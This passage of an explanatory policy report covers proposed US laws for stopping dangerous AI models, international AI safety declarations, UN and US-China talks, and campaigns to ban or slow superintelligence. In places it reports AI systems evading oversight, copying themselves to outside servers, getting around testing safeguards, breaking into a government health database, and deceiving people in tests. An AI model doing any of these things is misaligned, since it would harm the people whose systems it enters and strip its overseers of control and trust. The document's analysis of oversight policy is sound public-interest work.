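The three sponsors released a full discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the new proposals. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could require companies to limit how quickly their models' capabilities grow and keep humans meaningfully involved in development.

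In the Senate, Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act that week, which would create a licensing system for advanced models. Developers would have to justify releasing a model, whereas with an emergency order officials have to justify stopping it. Licensing would protect the public better when officials do not yet know how dangerous a model is. But it would also give officials routine control over releases, which Loesel fears they could use for political ends.

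### One official or several

Both July bills leave the final decision to one person. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce must consult the Under Secretary but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement. The Kill Switch Act requires Homeland Security to consult two other officials, but neither can veto the decision.

A single decision-maker can act quickly, and Congress and voters know whom to blame for a bad decision. If Commerce, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies all had to agree, any one of them could block an order while a model was attacking a hospital network, and each could blame the others afterward.

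The argument for sharing this power among several officials is that a single official may have the wrong expertise or incentives. The Commerce Department promotes American business and might hesitate to shut down a leading exporter. It also needs intelligence agencies to learn what attackers can already do. A Commerce Secretary might use an order to punish a company that had angered the president, and a second official with independent authority could refuse to agree.

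Consultation gives the Secretary the needed expertise but does little to prevent political abuse, because the Secretary can ignore the advice. The FRONTIER Act instead relies on hearings, time limits and notice to Congress, which seem better suited to an emergency than a veto. A reasonable compromise, which neither bill adopts, would let one official issue the first 45-day order and require a second to approve any renewal, when there would be more time to check the evidence.

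A sole decision-maker can also fail to act. Under the FRONTIER Act, nobody can compel the Secretary to issue an order after a verifier's warning. State attorneys general can sign up to receive verifiers' referrals, so they might know if the Secretary ignored one, but they could not stop the model themselves.

Passing both bills as written could also create confusion over whether Homeland Security could act. The FRONTIER Act would prevent other laws from authorizing restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk unless those laws mentioned its emergency section, and the Kill Switch Act doesn't mention it. Homeland Security could argue that it was responding to a past incident, but the company would probably argue that the real concern was future danger, so only Commerce could act.

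### Copied and openly released models

A shutdown order comes too late for open weights that people have already downloaded. Critics of shutdown powers can add that neither a thief who steals the weights nor a model that has copied itself to another company's servers will obey the order.

The FRONTIER Act is written to cover some copies. By default, an order covers modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. It binds the developer's affiliates and successors, as well as anyone who knows about the order and works with them on the banned activity. But a stranger who downloaded the weights before the order and works alone is probably not bound. American officials would also struggle to enforce an order against someone abroad.

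The Kill Switch Act applies mainly to companies that run models as a service. It could cover a large hosting company even if another firm had developed the model. Since the biggest models need expensive hardware, stopping a few large hosts might cut off many users, but it would not stop a well-funded criminal group or a foreign government from running a model on its own computers.

Supporters can reply that a shutdown power is still useful before copies spread. The FRONTIER Act's definition of deployment includes making a model available for copying, so the Secretary could suspend a planned release of weights. The act also requires developers to report stolen weights within 72 hours. Under the Kill Switch Act, a model gaining unauthorized access to its own weights counts as a covered incident, so Homeland Security could act before the model sent them anywhere. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future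 of Life Institute says, in a statement published by Lieu's office, that advanced models in controlled tests tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers.

Shutdown orders are therefore a reasonable precaution for models that a developer still controls. For openly released models, the important decision is whether to release them, and the July bills leave that to the developer unless an official can already show an imminent risk or a covered incident. The SAFE AI Act's tests and the MONITOR Act's licenses would involve the government in that decision earlier.

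### Where the bills stood in December 2026

None of these proposals had become law by early December.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Stricter state laws | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Secretary of Commerce | Displaced on disclosure, audits and incident reports | In House committees |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Commerce Department | Allowed | Published by Trahan, without a Republican sponsor |
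| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Not displaced | In House committee |
| SAFE AI Act | Secretary of Commerce | Allowed | Bipartisan discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department | Allowed | Introduced in the Senate |

The House sent the July FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce and its Science, Space, and Technology committees. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the sponsors, wanted a committee to debate and amend it in September. After the OpenAI incident, he also wanted to add rules on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). Eleven AI bills had passed committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In December, Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress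 With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that bills on subjects from copyright to kill switches were still in committee.

Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. If the SAFE AI Act became law in January 2027, the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the act's other measures would not take effect until mid-2028.

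## Joint declarations and the case for acting together

Even under the strictest of these bills, other countries would depend on an American official's decision. On September 23, 2026, Australia's prime minister revealed that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). An Australian law would have been hard to enforce against a laboratory in San Francisco. Supporters of international action therefore want governments to agree on common safeguards, which governments have tried to do since 2023, mainly through declarations.

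### Why one country may not be enough

Harm from AI can cross borders. A pathogen made with AI's help can spread with travelers, and an AI agent can reach computers in other countries over the internet. Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council that "none can contain alone" this danger, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). A country that forbids a dangerous model also gains little if a company elsewhere builds the same one.

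Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose the United States and China would both be safer if each spent six more months testing its new models. If only one waits, the other takes the lead, so neither waits. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement can help, but only if each side can see that the other is keeping it.

Companies face the same dilemma, and some have asked for help. Hsiao (2026), in *AI researchers urge international safeguards*, reported that more than 1,100 employees and executives of AI companies called in July 2026 for an international framework that could deliberately slow development. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly supported him, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*.

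This argument persuades only governments that take the danger seriously. Trump responded to Amodei by calling the existential threat from AI a "hoax". A president who believes that has no reason to give up a lead in exchange for safety. The case for joint action therefore depends largely on whether leaders can first agree on the evidence.

Supporters also think shared statements prepare governments for binding rules, because officials have to agree on what the dangers are and get to know the people they would later negotiate with. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was not binding, but governments later wrote much of it into two treaties that took effect in 1976. A similar 28-year wait may be too long for AI, which changes every few months.

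### Bletchley, November 2023

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the first declaration. New Zealand added its name in October 2024. The official text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), describes the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. The signers were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and listed "unintended issues of control" as a source of risk.

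The governments that signed the declaration gave developers of unusually powerful systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for ensuring that those systems are safe, including through testing. They promised to study the risks together and to build "respective" policies, meaning each country would write its own. The declaration sets no limit on what a developer may build and names no official who has to act.

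Cooperation with China did not extend to testing. On the summit's second day, ten countries, the EU and ten companies endorsed a separate statement on governments and developers working together on safety tests. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not list China among those countries. Tests can reveal what a model can do in a cyberattack, so governments had reason to share the results only with allies.

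### Seoul, May 2024

The next summit produced several texts, each backed by a different group. Leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the main one, the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). As its title suggests, safety was now one of three aims. The leaders called for frameworks that account for risk and support innovation, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

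The same leaders issued an annex on research, the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). It led to a network of government testing bodies, first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members later dropped "safety" from the name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

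Ministers of 27 countries and the EU described the dangers in more detail. In a statement reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database (2024), they recognized that "severe" risks could come from a model that helped people make chemical or biological weapons, or one that evaded human oversight through deception or by copying itself. They planned to work with companies on thresholds at which such risks would become severe without safeguards, and to have proposals ready for the next summit.

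The "The World and Japan" Database does not list China, one of the two leading AI powers, among the countries that agreed to the ministers' statement. Brazil and Ireland, which had joined at Bletchley, are also missing, while Mexico and New Zealand are new. The ministers described the dangers more exactly than the Bletchley declaration had, but they wrote "severe" where it had used "catastrophic".

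Sixteen companies made their own promises in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and a Chinese developer, Zhipu. Each company agreed to:

- assess a model's risks before releasing it and, as appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced;
- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds;
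- refrain from developing or deploying a model if it could not do so;
- publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France.

The fourth promise goes further than anything governments had accepted, because it covers development as well as release. But each company chooses its own thresholds, and the commitments don't name anyone to check whether the company respects them. California's SB 53 later made part of this arrangement enforceable.

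### Paris and New Delhi

France's AI Action Summit in February 2025 was much broader in scope than the earlier summits. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. They wanted to widen access to AI, avoid concentrated markets, protect workers and limit energy use. They praised the earlier summits' work on safety and noted the companies' commitments, but did not mention catastrophic risk or adopt the thresholds that ministers had discussed in Seoul.

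The United States and Britain refused to sign, for different reasons. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The Trump administration disliked the whole approach. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" and objected to heavy regulation.

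A year later, in New Delhi, more than 80 countries, including the United States, China and Britain, endorsed a declaration. It focused on spreading AI's benefits through access to computing, skills and scientific research. On safety, the signers called for secure and trustworthy AI and relied largely on voluntary measures led by industry. Companies had promised in Seoul not to build models they could not make safe. In New Delhi they also committed to sharing data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages.

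Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, led the American delegation. Shortly before the leaders' statement came out, he told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). His government could still sign the declaration because it did not create any global governance. The New Delhi declaration drew the most signatures of any of these texts, partly because it required so little of signatories.

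### The September call and the Paris Call

Leaders began to stress catastrophe again after the escapes and break-ins of summer 2026. On September 21, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission published a short appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signers included Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States or China. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the number of countries as 21.

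The leaders wrote that AI systems had got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorized access to real systems. They wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, with enough access for independent evaluators. They wanted governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". No earlier declaration had proposed such a body, although the leaders committed only to exploring one.

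President Emmanuel Macron hosted the next attempt on November 9. The Élysée's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), describes the risks of frontier models as "inherently global". Six governments signed on the first day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

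A day later, the list in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also named Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but no longer included the Japanese company Sakana AI. Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

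The signers do not use the word "catastrophic", but they describe the dangers more fully than anyone had since Seoul. They name cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and loss of control. They made three main commitments:

1. **A common way to evaluate models.** Signers will develop shared methods and publish findings that are not sensitive in a standard format, so that people can compare one model's results with another's.
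2. **Responsibility according to role.** Governments recognize the need for laws that settle who is accountable for large-scale damage, including across borders. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to maintain a way of shutting down models they control, even during training and internal use.
3. **Sharing warnings.** Governments and companies will work on common categories for incidents and on rapid alerts. Governments also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

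The shutdown promise covers the period before release, where the EU's AI Act may have a gap. The third commitment addresses a failure that has already happened. The Australian database was breached in June, but the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

The qualifications weaken these promises considerably. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them room to decline it. Governments agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. The declaration contains no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that it lacked teeth.

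The signers also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognized. That would be a strong commitment in a country with such standards, but OpenAI and Anthropic are American, and Congress has not given any federal authority the power to set them.

| Text | United States | China | Description of the gravest risks | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
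| Bletchley, November 2023 | Joined | Joined | "Catastrophic" harm | Developers above all; each government sets its own policy |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Joined | Did not join | "Severe" risks from weapons and evading oversight | Governments and companies, through shared thresholds |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Refused | Joined | No mention of catastrophe | Governments, mostly on access, work and energy |
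| New Delhi, February 2026 | Joined | Joined | General references to security and trust | Mostly industry, voluntarily |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Did not join | Did not join | "Serious risks" if AI escapes human control | Companies, governments and perhaps a new institution |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Did not join | Did not join | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Developers, under national authorities |

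Bletchley and New Delhi are the only declarations joined by both the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models. The Bletchley text discusses catastrophe in general terms, and the New Delhi text hardly addresses it. Fewer of the governments whose cooperation is needed have signed the declarations that are more specific about preventing a disaster.

### What the United Nations can do

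Every country can take part at the UN. The Center on International Cooperation notes that speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly's main debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assessed the Hugging Face incident, is one of two bodies the Assembly created in August 2025. Its members serve in a personal capacity and summarize the evidence without telling governments what policy to adopt. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel can publish short briefs between its annual reports. It has no right to enter a laboratory, so it depends largely on what companies and governments disclose.

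The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments and others exchange views but make no rules. Delegates at its launch in September 2025 discussed AI's social, economic and scientific effects but not its military uses, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, denied that the UN was starting to regulate AI, saying that regulation "stays where regulation can be done in sovereign jurisdictions", as quoted in NBC News's *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*.

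The Security Council can bind all UN members. On September 23, 2026, France convened the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. France argued that the subject belonged there because AI makes expertise in cyber, biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain. But the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain can each veto a resolution, so the Council could restrict a developer only if the United States and China, the governments it would most need to influence, consented.

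At the UN meeting, Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Altman asked for common standards to measure capabilities and risks. Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to verify what models can do.

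On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He cannot require governments to negotiate one. His term ends on December 31, 2026, so most of the effort will fall to his successor.

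### What Washington and Beijing agreed

An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the leading developers without needing the consent of nearly 200 countries. The two governments agreed on one narrow point in November 2024, when Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both sides included this in their written accounts of the meeting.

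Trump and Xi met in September 2026, days after Trump attacked international oversight at the UN. The United States then announced a dialogue on AI between the two governments and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump had recently begun to call AI "superintelligence", so the term does not necessarily limit the talks to future systems more capable than people.

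An incident channel between governments could prevent an accident from becoming a conflict. If an American company's agent escaped and disrupted a Chinese power grid, Chinese officials might suspect an attack. Washington could use the channel to quickly explain what had happened and help them stop the agent. This would work only if the company had told the US government in time, and the channel would not prevent the escape itself.

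The leaders went further when they met again in Shenzhen in November, though mostly in what they said. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. The Chinese government said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). A promise that exists only in one official's description is easy to deny or reinterpret. The phrase about human control is in writing, but it does not specify whether a developer must be able to shut down its agents, or which official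 would ensure that it can.

Even so, these talks may have achieved more than some of the summits. The Trump administration rejects global governance but was willing to deal directly with its main rival on incidents, which suggests it objects more to international institutions than to cooperation itself.

### More declarations, or a treaty with inspectors

Supporters of joint action disagree about what should come next. Some want more declarations and technical cooperation. Governments can agree on these in weeks and revise them when the technology changes. Companies can also sign them, unlike treaties. The Paris Call's common testing methods could be useful even if no treaty follows, because governments that measure different things cannot easily agree on a limit.

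Others think that declarations are no longer enough. In September 2025, hundreds of scientists, former officials and other public figures endorsed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI system may cross, with strong enforcement. The organizers included CeSIA, which later criticized the Paris Call. In *Statement* (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the calls for coordination at the UN but wanted "practical solutions". Some campaigners want a treaty to prohibit superintelligence, while others want it to require testing and safeguards.

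The case for a binding treaty follows from the prisoner's dilemma. A government that slows its own companies needs to know that its rival is doing the same, and a declaration gives it no way to check and no legal right to complain. A binding treaty provides the legal right, but not necessarily a way to check. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspection system, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history.

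Inspectors would need something to inspect. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips in data centers that use a great deal of electricity, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to use this:

1. Governments track who buys the chips, so that nobody can secretly collect enough for a large training run.
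2. The chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training.
3. The developer keeps records of the training and uses them to show inspectors that the snapshots match the run it declared.

Inspectors could then check whether a developer is complying with a limit on training without trusting the developer's word. The method works less well against dangers that do not require a large training run. A company might make an existing model more capable by letting it compute for longer, or a criminal might remove the safeguards from a model that anyone can download. Countries would also worry that foreign inspectors might steal trade secrets or learn about military uses.

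American politics is a further obstacle to a treaty. Two thirds of the senators present have to approve it, so in a full Senate 34 votes are enough to block it. A treaty is harder to abandon than an executive order, but a later president might still withdraw, as Trump did from a nuclear missile treaty with Russia in 2019.

A coalition could try to start without the United States and China. It would have some leverage, because only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japan supplies important equipment and materials. The Dutch government signed both recent calls, and Japan signed the second. Neither text proposes using this leverage, and restricting sales would hurt the signers' own companies and probably provoke retaliation.

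### The American objection

The United States has objected more and more often to international control of AI. In September 2025 Kratsios told the Security Council that "we totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". In New Delhi he argued that AI could not bring a better future if bureaucracies controlled it. Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that international oversight was a "globalist scheme" and that he would not stifle the technology's growth.

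Kratsios explained the position to the Security Council the next day, saying international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He did not accept that fears of losing control justified a pause or new global structures, and he offered to share the technology's benefits with allies, according to Borenstein and Peltz (2026) in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*. He also said countries should develop their own ability to understand and use AI, Anadolu Agency reported in *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*.

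The concern behind this is reasonable. Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress but not an international official. A slow international body might also prevent useful limits from changing with the technology, or enforce harmful ones. Gill is right that the existing UN bodies do not regulate anybody, but the leaders who signed the September call want to explore an institution with a role in standards and verification, so the drift Kratsios warned of is possible.

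The sovereignty objection is weaker against more modest proposals. A shared definition of an incident does not give a foreign official any control over an American company, and the United States has already accepted a channel for incidents with China. National control also cannot protect Americans from a model that another country fails to control. If the administration thinks that risk is negligible, its position is consistent, but it then rests on a judgment of the danger rather than on sovereignty.

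Other governments' positions also suit their own interests. Russia, too, wants each state to decide its own controls, according to 尚 and 谭 (2026) in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report by China's state news agency. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) notes that China does not oppose international oversight within the UN. China has a veto in the Security Council and many friendly governments in the General Assembly. In 2025 its vice foreign minister supported the UN's role and attacked "unilateralism and protectionism", terms China often uses for American restrictions on its access to technology. China has signed neither of the two recent calls for stricter control.

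Britain plans to try a smaller forum, the G20 group of major economies, which it will lead in 2027. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband said that AI would be central to discussions that year and that he wanted a single set of global safety standards. The G20 works by consensus and includes the United States, China and Russia, any one of which could block an agreement.

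## The case for governments to prohibit or slow superintelligence

Some campaigners think shared safety standards will not be enough, because nobody knows how to make the most powerful AI safe. They want governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, which they define as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Today's models surpass people in a growing number of fields but do not meet that definition.

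### The argument for a ban

The argument starts from the claim that nobody could control a superintelligent system with present methods. People supervise a model largely by checking its work, and they cannot reliably check work they do not understand. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (making a system pursue the goals people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The Hugging Face break-in had already shown that containment can fail, though OpenAI's agents were far from superintelligent.

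The prisoner's dilemma also makes it hard for any one company to stop for long. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost", reports Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. In late November Anthropic delayed training of its next model by six weeks, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. A company can evidently stop for weeks, but if it stopped for years while rivals continued, it would probably lose the customers and investors it depends on. Supporters therefore turn to governments, which can bind every company in their territory and negotiate with other governments about companies elsewhere.

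Advocates of a prohibition or slowdown also think that testing each model before release comes too late, because a system can do harm while its developer is still training it or using it internally. The most capable model in the figures Anthropic published in December was one the company used but had not released. If a system could defeat its developer's controls, the test itself might cause an accident, as OpenAI's evaluation did.

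These arguments support government control over development, but not necessarily a ban. Under the SAFE AI Act, for example, government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally. Supporters of prohibition must also argue that no available test could justify going ahead. Someone who expects safety methods to keep up with capabilities can accept the rest of the argument and still prefer licensing.

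### Bans, pauses and slowdowns

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which more than 71,000 people have signed. They include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed. The Center for AI Safety counted five Nobel laureates among the signers and called the group the broadest ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

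The statement is a single sentence, which helps explain how people with so little else in common could agree on it. Its signers want a prohibition that lasts until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence is safe and the public strongly supports it. But the statement does not specify who would decide whether scientists had agreed. A few prominent dissenters might keep the ban in place for decades, or a government in a hurry might declare a consensus too early.

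In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI has recruited more than 125 members of Parliament's two houses, according to Fortune (2026). Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the House of Lords, leads the effort. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for British parliamentarians lists supporters from several parties, including Viscount Camrose, a former Conservative minister for AI, and the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds. They agree that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, but they ask only for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, so their support for the campaign does not mean they all support a ban. ControlAI's head, Andrea Miotti, goes further and told California Insider that countries should prohibit superintelligence.

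ControlAI has also drafted a bill and presented it to the prime minister's office. At least one British supporter wants a law that makes pursuing superintelligence illegal, with the AI Security Institute as the regulator. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for German lawmakers is closer to Miotti's view, because it calls for an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence. Matthias Mieves, a member of the German parliament, supports it.

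The most detailed American proposal is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, released on September 23, 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building an advanced system and get approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

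Several employees of AI companies endorsed Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not take the gamble (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Cappelletti gave the bill little chance of passing in a Congress that had failed to agree on much milder rules.

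Sanders had already tried to limit the data centers that AI companies need. In March he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate and announced it with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The moratorium would cover upgrades as well as new construction, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Companies could still train models in their existing data centers.

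Others want to slow AI but do not ask for a ban. A group of online video creators with more than 300 million subscribers is collecting signatures for Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, which the Center for AI Safety plans to deliver to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. Dario Amodei of Anthropic rejects a stop or pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) instead proposes legislation that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

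| Proposal | Type | What governments would do | When the restriction would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Conditional ban | Prohibit the development of superintelligence | After broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| ControlAI's British statement | Regulation | Pass binding rules for the most powerful systems | No end date |
| ControlAI's German statement | Ban by treaty | Negotiate a prohibition that countries can verify | No end date |
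| Sanders-Casar bill, on superintelligence | Permanent ban | Prohibit development and deployment | Never |
| Sanders-Casar bill, on other advanced AI | Conditional pause | Halt development | Once a new department has rules and a review process |
| Data center moratorium | Conditional pause | Halt construction and upgrades | When Congress passes a broad AI law that expressly ends it |
| Team Human | Slowdown | Make international agreements | No end date |
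| Amodei's principles | Slowdown | Set speed limits by law | No end date |

### What enforcement would require

Officials need a threshold that they can measure before anyone has built a superintelligent system. The ban described in Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. This is a much lower threshold than outperforming everyone at nearly everything. The ban might cover models already on sale, depending on which humans a court compared them with and how many tasks it counted as a broad range.

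The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI. But models have already deceived people in tests, so officials would have to decide how much deception would put a system under the ban.

Training computation is easier to measure, but a ban that used the state laws' threshold of 10^26 operations could miss some of the most capable models. According to Faisal's account of Anthropic's disclosures, the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less computation than that, including some that advanced the frontier.

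Governments would also have to monitor chips and data centers, perhaps with the training snapshots that Yonadav Shavit proposed. Large data centers are hard to hide, but as developers learn to do more with each chip, inspectors would have to watch smaller facilities too, and there are many more of them.

A ban that covers more than one country's companies requires inspections abroad. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". American officials would need access to Chinese data centers, and Chinese officials would presumably demand access to American ones.

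Inside the United States, Sanders and Casar would punish individual violators with up to 20 years in prison and companies with the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means dissolution. The department they propose would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligent system. They would deal with other countries through agreements, work with allies and policies such as export controls. Export controls can slow a country that buys its chips abroad but do less to one that makes its own. Threatening a nuclear power with force could itself cause a catastrophe.

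### Cheating, state power and lost benefits

If most countries obeyed a ban, a government that cheated could end up with the only superintelligent system. Trump told the UN that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Amodei similarly writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

Supporters reply that an uncontrollable system is no use to the country that builds it. This should deter a government that believes it, but a rival that trusts its own engineers to stay in control still has a reason to cheat. The objection is therefore serious for a ban in one country, such as the Sanders-Casar ban, which would apply in the United States whether or not China agreed to one. It is weaker against a short pause. Trump also said that the United States leads China "by a lot", and a country with a large lead can give up some of it to work on safety.

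A ban would also give officials dangerous powers to decide which systems count as superintelligent, inspect private data centers and seek long prison sentences. Turner Loesel's worry about political abuse applies even more to officials who can dissolve a company. A government might forbid private companies to build superintelligence while its own military worked on it. The Sanders-Casar summary bans development by any "person or entity" but does not specify whether that includes federal agencies.

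Supporters can answer that governments already control nuclear material without running the rest of the economy, and that whoever controlled a superintelligent system would have far more power than a regulator. These are good reasons to accept some government control, but they do not justify vague definitions. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety campaign group that supports the AI Kill Switch Act, said a "more measured approach" was necessary, though it praised Sanders and Casar for taking the problem seriously.

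Apart from losing to authoritarian states, Amodei is most concerned about the benefits people would forgo, especially in medicine. ControlAI answers that specialized AI can advance science and improve public services without superintelligence. Casar also expects medical breakthroughs under his bill. ControlAI's answer holds for tools that do one job, such as reading scans. But if general systems turn out to be much better at research, a ban would delay some cures, and people would die who might have lived. This harm grows the longer a ban lasts, so it is the strongest objection to a permanent ban.

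### The dispute over how to measure capability

OpenAI and Anthropic agree that the industry should be able to slow down, but they disagree about how to tell when it should. In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that companies set common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. If the model gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, its loss is the average of −ln p over the text, and its perplexity is e^loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower loss and perplexity.

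Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, turned this into a broader proposal on November 30. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call it imperative to keep building smarter AI but want limits on how far its abilities exceed people's. Companies would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Constantin notes that the proposal gives no number for that limit, names nobody to check compliance and sets no penalty.

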